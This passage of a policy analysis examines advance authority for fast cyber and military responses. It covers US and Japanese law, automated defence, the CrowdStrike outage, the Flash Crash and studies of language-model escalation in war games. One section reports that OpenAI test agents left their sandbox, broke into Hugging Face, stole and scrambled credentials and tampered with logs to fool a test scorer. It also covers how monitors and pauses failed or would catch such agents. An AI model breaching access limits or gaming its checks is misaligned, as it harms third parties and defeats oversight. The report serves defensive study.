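The same centre has another unit, the Threat Disruption Center, that does rely on permission given in advance. The Justice and Homeland Security departments announced it on 19 November 2026. Investigators there pass information about scams to companies, which can pause a victim's payment, take down a malicious web domain or ban a scammer's account. According to Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026), companies can do this independently "under their terms of service", while the government handles investigations and seizures.

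A bank does not need the attorney general's approval to hold a suspicious transfer, because its customers accepted that possibility when they opened their accounts. The legal consultation took place earlier, when lawyers wrote the account terms. Such holds are also mostly reversible, so a wrongly paused payment causes the customer some delay and annoyance. Heith Janke, an FBI official, said that every hour before a response gives criminals more time to launder the money.

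*DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026) reports early figures from TRM Labs, the unit's main contractor. The company said that the unit had moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites, added more than 6,600 cryptocurrency addresses to a screening network and identified 101 new fraud networks. These figures measure activity and do not show how much money victims kept or how many of the sites and addresses were innocent.

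### Objections to the memorandum

Critics of the August memorandum worry about hitting the wrong party, retaliation and lawsuits. The day after Trump signed it, Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings about escalation and attribution (establishing who is behind an attack).

The programme may target criminals but not governments, which makes attribution hard because some groups are partly both. The memorandum excludes a group only if it is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under one's direction, and officials are to assume that it is neither unless they have clear intelligence to the contrary. A gang that steals for itself and sometimes works for its country's spies is therefore a permitted target. Suppose that 10 of 200 proposed targets are really state units posing as criminals, and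 that American intelligence has clear evidence of this in only five cases. The other five would be approved as criminal targets. The assumption speeds up approval because officials do not have to prove that neither exclusion applies, but whoever suffers the foreign state's response would bear the consequences of a mistake.

*Private Sector Hackers*, an analysis by the Washington law firm Steptoe, warns that a company that disrupts a state-linked gang could become a target of state-backed hackers. Foreign governments might also see the programme as an escalation and attack other American companies, including those not involved in it. Steptoe adds that politicians in corrupt countries often protect criminal groups, which makes the scam centres of Southeast Asia more politically sensitive targets than they appear.

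There is little sign of retaliation so far. The Fair Observer opinion article *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* points out that China revised its law on mobilising civilians for national defence 16 days after Trump signed the memorandum. But legislatures rarely draft and pass a revision in 16 days, so the timing is weak evidence that the two are connected.

The objection about lawsuits is stronger. Companies would be breaking into computers in countries with their own laws against it, and an American exemption does not bind a foreign court. Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026) says that many of these activities remain unlawful in the United States and around the world. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) say in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*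 that the government's immunity from lawsuits may not cover its contractors. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *When Companies Become Cyber Combatants* (2026), expects liability to become an issue "when legal authorities evaporate", which could happen if a later president cancelled the programme. *License to Hack*, from the law firm Crowell, adds that a company using autonomous AI tools could exceed its approved limits faster than a person could notice, and then lose its bond or face civil claims.

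The administration bases its case mostly on the scale of the crime. Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House, which blames outdated rules and poor coordination for letting the criminals thrive. It responds to the worry about mistakes by pointing to the approval process, with vetted companies, rigorous review and government control throughout. This reasonably addresses the fear of companies taking the law into their own hands, but it addresses attribution less well, because the directors will often depend on evidence from the company that proposed the operation, and that company may have a client who wants it done.

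In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, a CSIS analysis, Harding (2026) considers the programme an important signal to adversaries that the United States is hardening its position, but says much depends on how the government implements it and how much risk companies will accept. Aaron Turner told IANS that the programme might let talented people form start-ups and win work that used to go to large contractors.

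The administration had seemed doubtful about the idea a few months earlier. According to Defense One (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said shortly after the national cyber strategy came out in March that he was not talking about companies "engaged in a cyber offensive campaign". He described companies that shared information and tools so that the government could respond. The August programme goes further, though the government still decides on every operation.

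### Japan's law on active cyber defence

Japan's parliament passed its active cyber defence law on 16 May 2025 as a pair of acts. According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), a study by a company that sells threat intelligence, Act 42 deals with reporting, monitoring and oversight. Act 43 amends the laws governing the police and the Self-Defence Forces so that they may enter and neutralise a computer that somebody is using for an attack. The parts take effect at different times:

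- The reorganisation of the government's cybersecurity offices took effect on 1 July 2025.
- The independent oversight commission began on 1 April 2026.
- The reporting duties and the power to neutralise servers took effect on 1 October 2026.
- The monitoring power must take effect by 23 November 2027.

The monitoring power will let the government collect and analyse communications data to find attacks before they do damage, and telephone and internet carriers may have to help. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. Japan Today's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers* reports that the system would partially restrict that right, which has raised questions about how to prevent overuse.

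Japan can therefore disable attacking servers more than a year before it has the monitoring that should help find them. Until then, it depends largely on victims and other sources to find them. Operators of power plants, railways and other key infrastructure must now report breaches, but they can do so only after someone has noticed a problem. For now, the law does more for response than for detection, while the American programme does the opposite.

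When the government learns of an actual or imminent attack, officials discuss whether to neutralise the server, in the National Security Council if necessary. The oversight commission, chaired by Hiroko Kondo, a former head of the Sapporo High Court, then gives final permission, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. TechRadar's *Japan joins list of countries turning towards offensive cyber operations* also describes case-by-case authorisation.

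Neither article mentions the law's exception for urgent cases. If the police have no time to get the commission's approval, they may act first and must notify it promptly afterwards. This is the part of the law closest to pre-delegation, because parliament has authorized officers in advance to act without the commission's approval under a stated condition. The exception does not remove the government's own deliberations, so an operation that ministers want to discuss must still wait for that discussion.

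It is too early to tell how much time these measures save. Before October, Japanese officers had no lawful way to take such action, and the law created an approval chain for it. Nearly every operation will also raise a diplomatic question. Recorded Future cites a Japanese count in which 99.4 per cent of attack-related traffic came from foreign addresses. An address shows where a computer is but not who controls it, so officers will often face the third-country problem that divided the Pentagon and the State Department.

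| | American memorandum | Japanese law |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Vetted companies, on the government's behalf | Police and the Self-Defence Forces |
| Permitted target | Foreign criminal groups | Computers that somebody is using for an attack |
| Who approves | Two officials who run the programme | The government, then an independent commission |
| Urgent cases | The company notifies the centre | Officers may act first and notify the commission |
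| Position in late 2026 | Signed, with no published procedures | In force, except for monitoring |

The difference in targets also affects speed. An American director has to decide whether a group is criminal or part of a state, which can take investigators months. A Japanese officer mainly has to show that a particular machine is taking part in an attack, which may be clear from its traffic within minutes. Who is behind the machine still matters for the risk of retaliation, but the officer need not wait to find out before having a legal basis to act.

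### Approval before the act and review after it

The break-even model can also show when it is worth asking a commission first. Suppose an attack again does $10,000 of damage a minute and the commission takes three hours to decide at night, so the delay adds $1.8 million to the damage from each real attack. Suppose also that neutralising an innocent server costs its owner $600,000 and that the commission would stop two out of three such mistakes, saving an average of $400,000 per mistaken proposal. On these invented numbers, prior approval is worthwhile only if officers make more than 4.5 mistaken proposals for each real attack.

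Later review can recover part of the loss if the action can be undone. If the commission, once notified, can restore a wrongly disabled server, it might halve the harm from the mistakes that prior approval would have prevented. In that case prior approval saves only $200,000 more than later review, and the threshold rises to nine. If the action erases the only copy of the data, later review recovers nothing and the threshold stays at 4.5.

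The result changes if the attack has not yet started. Criminals may take days to prepare, and a three-hour wait for approval then does no harm, so even a commission that rarely catches a mistake is worth asking. This supports the Japanese arrangement, which requires prior approval except in cases that cannot wait.

Such an exception is weak because the officer who wants to act also decides whether there is time to ask the commission. American units in Afghanistan stretched the meaning of hostile intent to avoid asking headquarters, and Japanese police could come to regard every attack as urgent. But police claims of urgency are easier to check than soldiers' claims of hostile intent. Computers usually record when an attack began and when officers noticed it, so the commission can work out whether it could have answered in time. It could also publish how often officers used the exception,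 so that the public could see whether it was becoming routine.

Review after an operation also depends on who the reviewer is. The memorandum requires an evaluation of each American company at least once a year, but it does not assign an outside body to review operations. The directors who approved an operation will report on the programme's progress. An operation that affects Americans may need a court's authorisation beforehand. If a company disables a foreigner's server by mistake, the memorandum gives the foreigner no right to sue the American government.

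## Automated and AI defence of computer networks

Japanese police and American contractors need approval because they break into other people's computers. A company defending its own computers can give that approval itself, once, when it installs the defensive software. The software may then block, disconnect or delete things without further approval.

### Why the owner may decide alone

An owner is free to disconnect his own machine, and a program with his standing permission to disconnect it acts on the same authority. If the program is wrong, most of the harm falls on the owner and on the staff and customers who use his network under his terms, so no foreign government has a reason to protest. The owner can see what happened, reconnect the machine and change the rule the same afternoon.

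The permission covers only systems that the defender owns or whose owners have consented. PPD-20's definition of network defence set the same limit. To stop an attacker's program on a rented server, a company has to ask the hosting firm to act, and the firm's staff may be off duty.

Defenders may be unable to cancel stolen passwords and digital keys that belong to another organisation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. OpenAI could not cancel them and had to contact Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Each company could have acted within minutes on its own side, but for a week neither knew that they were dealing with the same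 incident.

### From an alert to a shutdown

Defenders commonly choose among five steps. The table lists them from the least harmful mistake to the most harmful. Practice varies between organisations.

| Step | Harm if it is a mistake | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | An analyst loses some minutes | Automatic |
| Block traffic to or from an address | A customer or supplier cannot connect | Automatic for known threats |
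| Isolate a machine from the network | One employee, or all the users of a server, must stop work | Often automatic for laptops; a person usually decides for servers |
| Cancel credentials | People and programs that rely on them lose access | Sometimes automatic for one user; a person usually decides for administrators and shared accounts |
| Shut down a service | Everybody who uses it loses it | A person decides, often a senior one |

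The break-even model explains most of this pattern. In the earlier invented example, acting without approval saved $1.18 million per attack. Suppose a wrong block costs $500, a wrong isolation $2,000, wrongly cancelling a department's passwords $20,000 and wrongly shutting down an online shop $5 million. Automatic blocking then pays off with up to 2,360 false actions per real attack, isolation with up to 590 and password cancellation with up to 59. Automatic shutdown pays off only if there are more than four real attacks for each false one.

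If the software produces 300 false triggers for each real attack, the owner should let it block and isolate, and leave the other two steps to a person. Requiring a second, independent warning sign might cut false triggers to 30 per real attack, which would also make automatic cancellation worthwhile. But the second sign may come late or not at all.

Even if the system only raises alerts, an analyst who takes 20 minutes over each of those 300 false alarms will spend 100 hours on them for every real attack, and will probably start to skim them.

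Isolating a machine, the mildest step, is not always enough, because an attacker who has already copied a key from it can use that key elsewhere. At Hugging Face, the agents had copied live credentials and shared them with one another within 26 minutes of first reading data from a production server. A rule that isolated the server after half an hour would have been too slow unless it also cancelled the credentials.

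### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they left messages for one another on an internal server, reached the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

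In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct over six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators concentrated on what the agents did and why, so the record of the defenders' decisions comes mainly from the two companies.

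| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
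| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents read secret data from a Hugging Face production server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands there |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI gets an alert about unusual activity on its own network |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the tests |
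| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The first sighting, in May, apparently led to no general halt. On 27 June the responders had linked the activity to the test and knew that agents were using the server to send messages and reach other parts of the network. No approval chain delayed them, but someone on call considered stopping the run and advised against it.

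Responders acted more firmly on 5 July. They took the server offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials, and closed the weakness they knew about. But the leaders of incident response still did not understand that agents in separate tests were cooperating, and OpenAI resumed the tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

An order to stop might have changed the decision of 27 June, but a wider permission would not have, because the staff did not think they needed to use it. An automatic stop would also have halted every run that set off the same alarm for an innocent reason, but that seems acceptable for a test that can start again the next morning.

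### The weekend at Hugging Face

The agents first read Hugging Face's data early on a Saturday and took their last action about 57 hours later, on Monday afternoon. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers) in under 13 hours.

It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it detected the attack on Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on the Thursday, puts the detection "earlier this week". Both accounts can be right if software picked up signs on Saturday and people understood them on Monday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary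 of Hugging Face's later reconstruction, supports that reading. Several security tools gave warnings, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while the attack was under way.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which shortens detection and reporting. Permission to isolate servers would have helped only after a person or program had recognised that the warnings were related. If that had happened by midnight on Saturday, and the defenders had cut off the affected servers and cancelled the stolen credentials, they might have prevented the roughly 5,000 actions recorded on Sunday and Monday. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in total, but that count starts on 9 July, when the agents were still working outside Hugging Face.

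### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The delay that advance authority could most clearly have prevented came after the attack had ended. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders didn't begin to stop the tests until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

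OpenAI has now written a rule for such cases. A separate system of AI monitors reads the agents' reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If both steps had taken the full 30 minutes on 19 July, the pause would have come at 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

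On 27 June the agents kept running because nobody had shown that they needed to be stopped. The new rule would have required them to stop unless somebody showed that it was safe to continue. The responders had good evidence that the alert was real, so they could hardly have cleared it.

OpenAI is also building a mechanism to end a test if the people it pages do not answer. Like the Soviet Perimeter system, it would act when humans fail to respond, but the action it is permitted to take is far less dangerous. If the staff are merely out of reach, OpenAI loses some computing time and runs the test again.

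A pause also requires finding everything that needs to be paused. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board. By 23 July staff reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version of the model still in use. Authority to shut a system down in 30 minutes would not have shortened that search. OpenAI is developing tools that halt tests by type, which might make such searches faster.

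Pre-delegated authority and standing rules would not have protected Hugging Face on 11 July, because the alert of 19 July came six days after the break-in ended. The delays that harmed Hugging Face were those of 27 June and 5 July, which were failures of judgement and reporting.

### How well the AI defenders worked

Both companies used AI in their defence, and both published results that fall well short of a controlled measurement.

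Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security warnings from noise. The company credits the model with flagging the intrusion but gives no detection time, and the weekend's missed connections suggest that detection was not fast. The gain was clearer in the investigation, where AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline and list the stolen credentials. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but nobody did the same work by hand for comparison.

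Cancelling all the stolen credentials may have mattered more than cancelling them quickly. The agents had scrambled much of what they stole, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze's summary. Investigators found the rest after working out the scrambling. A defender who cancelled only the credentials found in the first search would have left three out of four working.

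During the investigation, Hugging Face also ran into a problem nobody had planned for. It first gave the attack logs to other companies' commercial models, but their safety filters blocked them, because a request to decode an attack looks much the same whoever makes it. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone may download, and ran it on its own computers. A supplier's rules can prevent an AI defender from working, however much authority its owner has given it. Testing the tool on real attack data beforehand would reveal this problem.

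After reviewing the incident, OpenAI concluded that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, a second tool, which reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run the company examined.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them on an incident whose outcome it already knew, and it improved its detection methods with hindsight. A test on known attacks also measures only how many the monitor catches, so a monitor that flagged every action would score perfectly. Suppose 100 actions in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions. It would flag 95 dangerous actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a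 hundred would be real. OpenAI's report gives no false alarm rate, and without one an owner cannot tell whether the monitor should pause tests by itself or only alert someone.

And the page has to persuade someone. OpenAI's older tools did raise an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

The agents also tried to hide their cheating. According to Greenblatt's summary, Wijk and colleagues found them tampering with logs to fool the test's scoring program. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw altered the records its monitors rely on, and that the agents were targeting the automatic scorer and hardly ever human reviewers. This is somewhat reassuring, but an AI defender depends on its records, so the owner should keep them where the monitored agents have no write access.

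### Emergency directives under NSPM-12

A government's networks are hard to defend because they belong to dozens of agencies, and a weakness in one agency's network may exist in all the others. The White House memorandum NSPM-12, *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), addresses this problem for the computers that handle the most sensitive military and intelligence work. President Trump signed it on 12 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

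The memorandum makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, the "National Manager" for these systems. The director may send the head of any agency an emergency directive to take "any lawful action with respect to the operation" of such a system to protect it. The power also covers systems that contractors run for an agency.

Either of two triggers is enough:

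- a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk that is a substantial danger to the security of these systems;
- intelligence that an adversary has the capability and the intent to target them.

The director could order every agency to disconnect a faulty product on the day someone discovers the fault, because no attack has to be under way. The directive goes through each agency's chief information officer or another designated official, and the agency's staff carry it out. This removes a round of consultation between agencies, but reaching the official and doing the work still take time.

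The National Manager's emergency directives must predate NSPM-12, because it tells a committee to review his existing orders within 90 days and exempts those directives from the review. The committee, which represents the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office and the NSA, takes over his other binding orders and either adopts them as its own or lets them lapse. The National Manager keeps the power to act alone in an emergency.

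Giving routine rules to a committee and urgent ones to a single official is sensible, and resembles the urgent-case exception in Japan's law. It also has the same weakness, since the director judges for himself whether a risk is "substantial". The clause giving him this power sets no expiry date for a directive and does not require it to be justified afterwards. His deputy sits on the committee, so the other members would probably hear about a bad directive. The agencies would certainly notice one, because their own systems would stop.

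### The CrowdStrike outage

An order sent to every network at once can spread a mistake as quickly as a fix. In the best-known example, which involved no attacker, the mistake spread through Falcon, a program sold by the American security company CrowdStrike. Falcon runs deep inside a computer's operating system and can stop malicious software by itself. Many large organisations had installed it on nearly all their Windows machines.

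On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a routine file that told its security software, Falcon, what behaviour to look for. The file made Falcon try to read a twenty-first item of data when it had been given only twenty, which crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The failures affected banks, led airlines to cancel flights and hospitals to postpone treatment, and took broadcasters off the air.

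The customers had not approved that file. They could choose to run an older version of the program itself, but CrowdStrike sent files of this kind to everyone immediately, because a new attack might be spreading. Their standing permission therefore let Falcon act on their machines and also let CrowdStrike change how Falcon acted on all of them, at any hour.

The timing of the failures was a bigger problem than their number. If the 8.5 million crashes had been spread evenly over a year, there would have been about 23,000 a day worldwide, and repair desks would have coped.

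CrowdStrike withdrew the file fairly quickly, after 78 minutes, but this did little for the machines that had already crashed, since they could not stay running long enough to receive a correction. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, often in person. The update was reversible in principle, but it had disabled the channel needed to reverse it. The same can happen with ordinary containment. A program that isolates a machine should leave it able to receive instructions from the security team, and one that cancels administrators' passwords should spare an account that can restore them.

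Releasing a file in stages limits the damage if it is faulty. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to one machine in a hundred and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed before anyone stopped the release, instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 per cent would have gone without the new protection for that hour, which matters mainly when an attack is spreading. The company later adopted staged releases for these files and gave customers more control over when they arrive. An owner could reserve all-at-once releases for attacks in progress and require a named person to order them.

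Staging does not help when the shared weakness is in a tool that everybody already uses. The commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face would also have refused every other customer with the same kind of logs, including companies that relied on them for defence in the middle of an emergency.

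## Escalation when automated systems respond to each other

A single faulty file caused the CrowdStrike outage. Automatic rules can also do harm when each works as its owner intended but their actions trigger one another. The best-measured example comes from financial markets, where exchanges record the time and price of every trade.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, with American share prices already falling, a fund manager set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund manager used a program to sell them, starting at 2:32 p.m. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

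A rule like this normally keeps a large sale from standing out in a busy market. That afternoon, much of the activity came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. For about nine minutes they bought what the program sold. Over the next three they resold it, which raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Then for a minute and a half they mostly traded contracts among themselves, because few other buyers wanted them. According to the regulators' final report, in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

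Once trading became rapid enough, the program's own sales could cause it to sell more. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 trades within the minute (1 divided by 0.09), it would sell more in the next minute, even if no new buyer had appeared.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by as much as 998.5 points, or about 9 per cent, most of it within minutes. The episode lasted about 36 minutes, and prices recovered much of the loss.

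At 2:45:28, CME's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. The software pauses the market when these orders would drive the price outside a permitted range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The E-mini was at its lowest price of the day, and it began to rise when trading resumed.

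CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally. The exchange had an interest in praising its own software, but slides that the regulators prepared that month (SEC (2010)) also date the rebound to the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* supports this reading too, reporting that the fund manager's program went on selling until 2:51, while the price was rising. The market could evidently absorb the program's sales once other traders' computers had stopped amplifying them. However, E-minis had become cheap enough to attract buyers before long even without the pause, and a single event cannot show how soon they would have come.

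The pause covered only futures. Many individual shares kept falling after it, and some sold for a penny, so the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short if a major news event moved the market.

### Circuit breakers

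American exchanges also have circuit breakers that stop trading in all shares at once. They introduced the first ones after the crash of October 1987. The present thresholds, in force since 2013, are set by the size of the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close.

| Fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 per cent | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is already 3:25 p.m. |
| 13 per cent | The same |
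| 20 per cent | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

A circuit breaker is a standing rule that can only stop activity. Nobody has to judge why prices are falling, and a false trigger delays traders by just 15 minutes.

The rule in force in 2010 did not halt trading during the Flash Crash. Its first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, slightly more than the Dow lost, and even a fall of that size did not halt trading after 2:30 p.m. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and added separate limits for individual shares.

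The new breakers had their first real test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Falls of 7 per cent stopped trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On three of those days the index closed lower than it had been at the halt. It lost 12 per cent on the 16th but never reached the second threshold. The halts did not reverse the falls in the way the E-mini pause seemed to, but this time there was a real reason for prices to drop. A halt cannot remove that reason, but it gives people time to read the news and find buyers.

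The main objection to circuit breakers is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell first and so trigger it. This happened in China in January 2016, after it introduced a breaker with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. Prices hit both on the first day, and both again three days later, when the market was open for less than half an hour. The regulator withdrew the rule after four trading days. A working group of American exchanges and trading firms reviewed the halts of March 2020 and found no sign of a magnet effect. The wider gap between the American thresholds may explain the difference, since a trader who sees the first halt has less reason to fear that the second is minutes away.

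Halting trading in one security can also make others harder to price. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price a fund when some of the shares it held had stopped trading.

### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who described how Aegis crews set their rules, thinks armed forces could produce a "flash war", in which fighting escalates faster than anyone can control. Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that regulators can halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such safeguard. Each military gains by reacting faster than its opponent, so once one side takes people out of a decision, the other is under pressure to do the same. Rivals also keep their software secret, so nobody can test beforehand how their systems will interact.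 In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre again cited share trading, where people cannot intervene within milliseconds, as a preview of such a war.

Whether an exchange of fire grows depends on both sides' rules. Suppose each automatic response by one side is *a* times as forceful as the act that triggered it, and each response by the other is *b* times as forceful. The exchange grows if *a* × *b* is more than 1 and fades if it is less. If both values were 1.2, for illustration, the twentieth response would be about 38 times as forceful as the first act and, at ten seconds per response, would come after 3 minutes 20 seconds. Values above 1 can be lawful, since the American standing rules allow a commander to use more force than the attacker did.

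But if one side holds its responses to 0.8, the product drops to 0.96 and the exchange slowly fades. One side can therefore prevent a runaway exchange without the other's agreement, if it can roughly predict the other's responses and can safely answer weakly. Real escalation is less smooth, because a rule may jump from shooting down drones to bombing the base that launched them.

Phalanx fires only at objects approaching the ship. Destroying a missile does no damage to the country that launched it, so that country's systems have nothing to respond to, and *a* is close to zero. The Patriot errors of 2003 started no exchange because the aircraft were friendly. In the model, the dangerous rules are those that strike back at the source of an attack, such as artillery that automatically shells an enemy launcher. In cyber conflict, a program that deletes an attacker's tools from a foreign server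 looks like a break-in to the server's owner, whose own defences may respond. The deletion and the response can both happen within seconds, so this case most resembles the Flash Crash.

The comparison with markets is weaker in other respects:

- CME could pause every trader at once, but no authority can pause two armies.
- Exchanges cancelled the worst trades afterwards, and nobody can cancel a missile strike.
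- Falling prices attract buyers, but a growing battle does not automatically attract peacemakers.
- Launchers run out of missiles and take time to reload, which slows a battle in a way that nothing slows a trading program.

The first two differences make a flash war worse than a flash crash, and the last makes it less likely. No flash war has happened, so the argument relies on analogy and on what people know about the weapons.

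The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes adapting the stock market's circuit breakers for individual shares to military AI. A military could, for example, let a system return fire three times in an hour and then require a person's approval. But an exchange stops buyers and sellers together, while this limit would stop only one side, so an enemy who learned of it could provoke three responses and then attack. This is a serious objection to limiting the interception of incoming missiles, but a much weaker one to limiting strikes on enemy territory, where a delay of some minutes does less harm.

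A 2015 Defense One article compared the Flash Crash with a Soviet false alarm in 1983. The Oko warning system reported American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was wrong and did not pass it on as an attack. The article recommends keeping a person in such systems as a "human circuit breaker". Petrov had minutes to think, though, and no person could have stepped in during the 14 seconds of rapid E-mini trading. An automatic pause interrupted the trading and gave people time to return to the market.

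### War games with people in them

RAND ran a war game on escalation involving autonomous systems for its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Wong and colleagues. Human players commanded forces that included these systems and could choose how much the systems did by themselves. The systems' speed led to unintended escalation in the game.

The players also used the autonomy settings to show resolve. That gives a government a reason to choose a fast setting even when it has no military need for the speed, which leaves it less time to correct a mistake. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly an opponent's attempts to calm things down. They call the study exploratory. One game can show how such an escalation might happen but not how often it would, and players who risk no lives may turn the settings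 up more readily than real commanders.

The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a more recent game in which fifteen NATO attachés and senior officers faced a Russian team run by ChatGPT. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The organisers' prompt required the model to assess the risk of escalation on each of the five turns. That instruction may have made the model more cautious, so the game is better evidence about the officers than about ChatGPT.

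### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment in which language models made all the decisions. In each simulation, eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, spent 14 turns choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, all long since superseded, in three scenarios: one with no initial conflict, one that began after an invasion and one that began after a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

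Severity scores for each action ranged from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, with posturing at 4, non-violent escalation at 12 and violence at 28. The table shows the scenario without an initial conflict.

| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
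| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |

GPT-4-Base had no training to follow instructions or avoid harm, and no company would have released it as a product. It chose nuclear action more than thirty times as often as any other model, which suggests that such training makes a large difference. All five models were more escalatory on average at the end than at the start, but most of those increases were not statistically significant.

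The percentages are more useful than the scores, which can mislead because they add up actions. GPT-4 used no violence in this scenario, yet it scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, which used nuclear weapons, because GPT-4 took about three times as many actions. Rivera and colleagues also tried two other sets of weights, but changing the weights cannot fix a score that rises with the number of actions.

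*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple, non-technical changes to an earlier war game made the models escalate much less. If so, escalation depends heavily on how the operator sets up the system, which is encouraging only if operators make such changes.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players moved at once, each announcing an intention and then choosing an action that did not have to match it. The actions ranged from complete surrender, which Payne scored at −95, to strategic nuclear war, at 1000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

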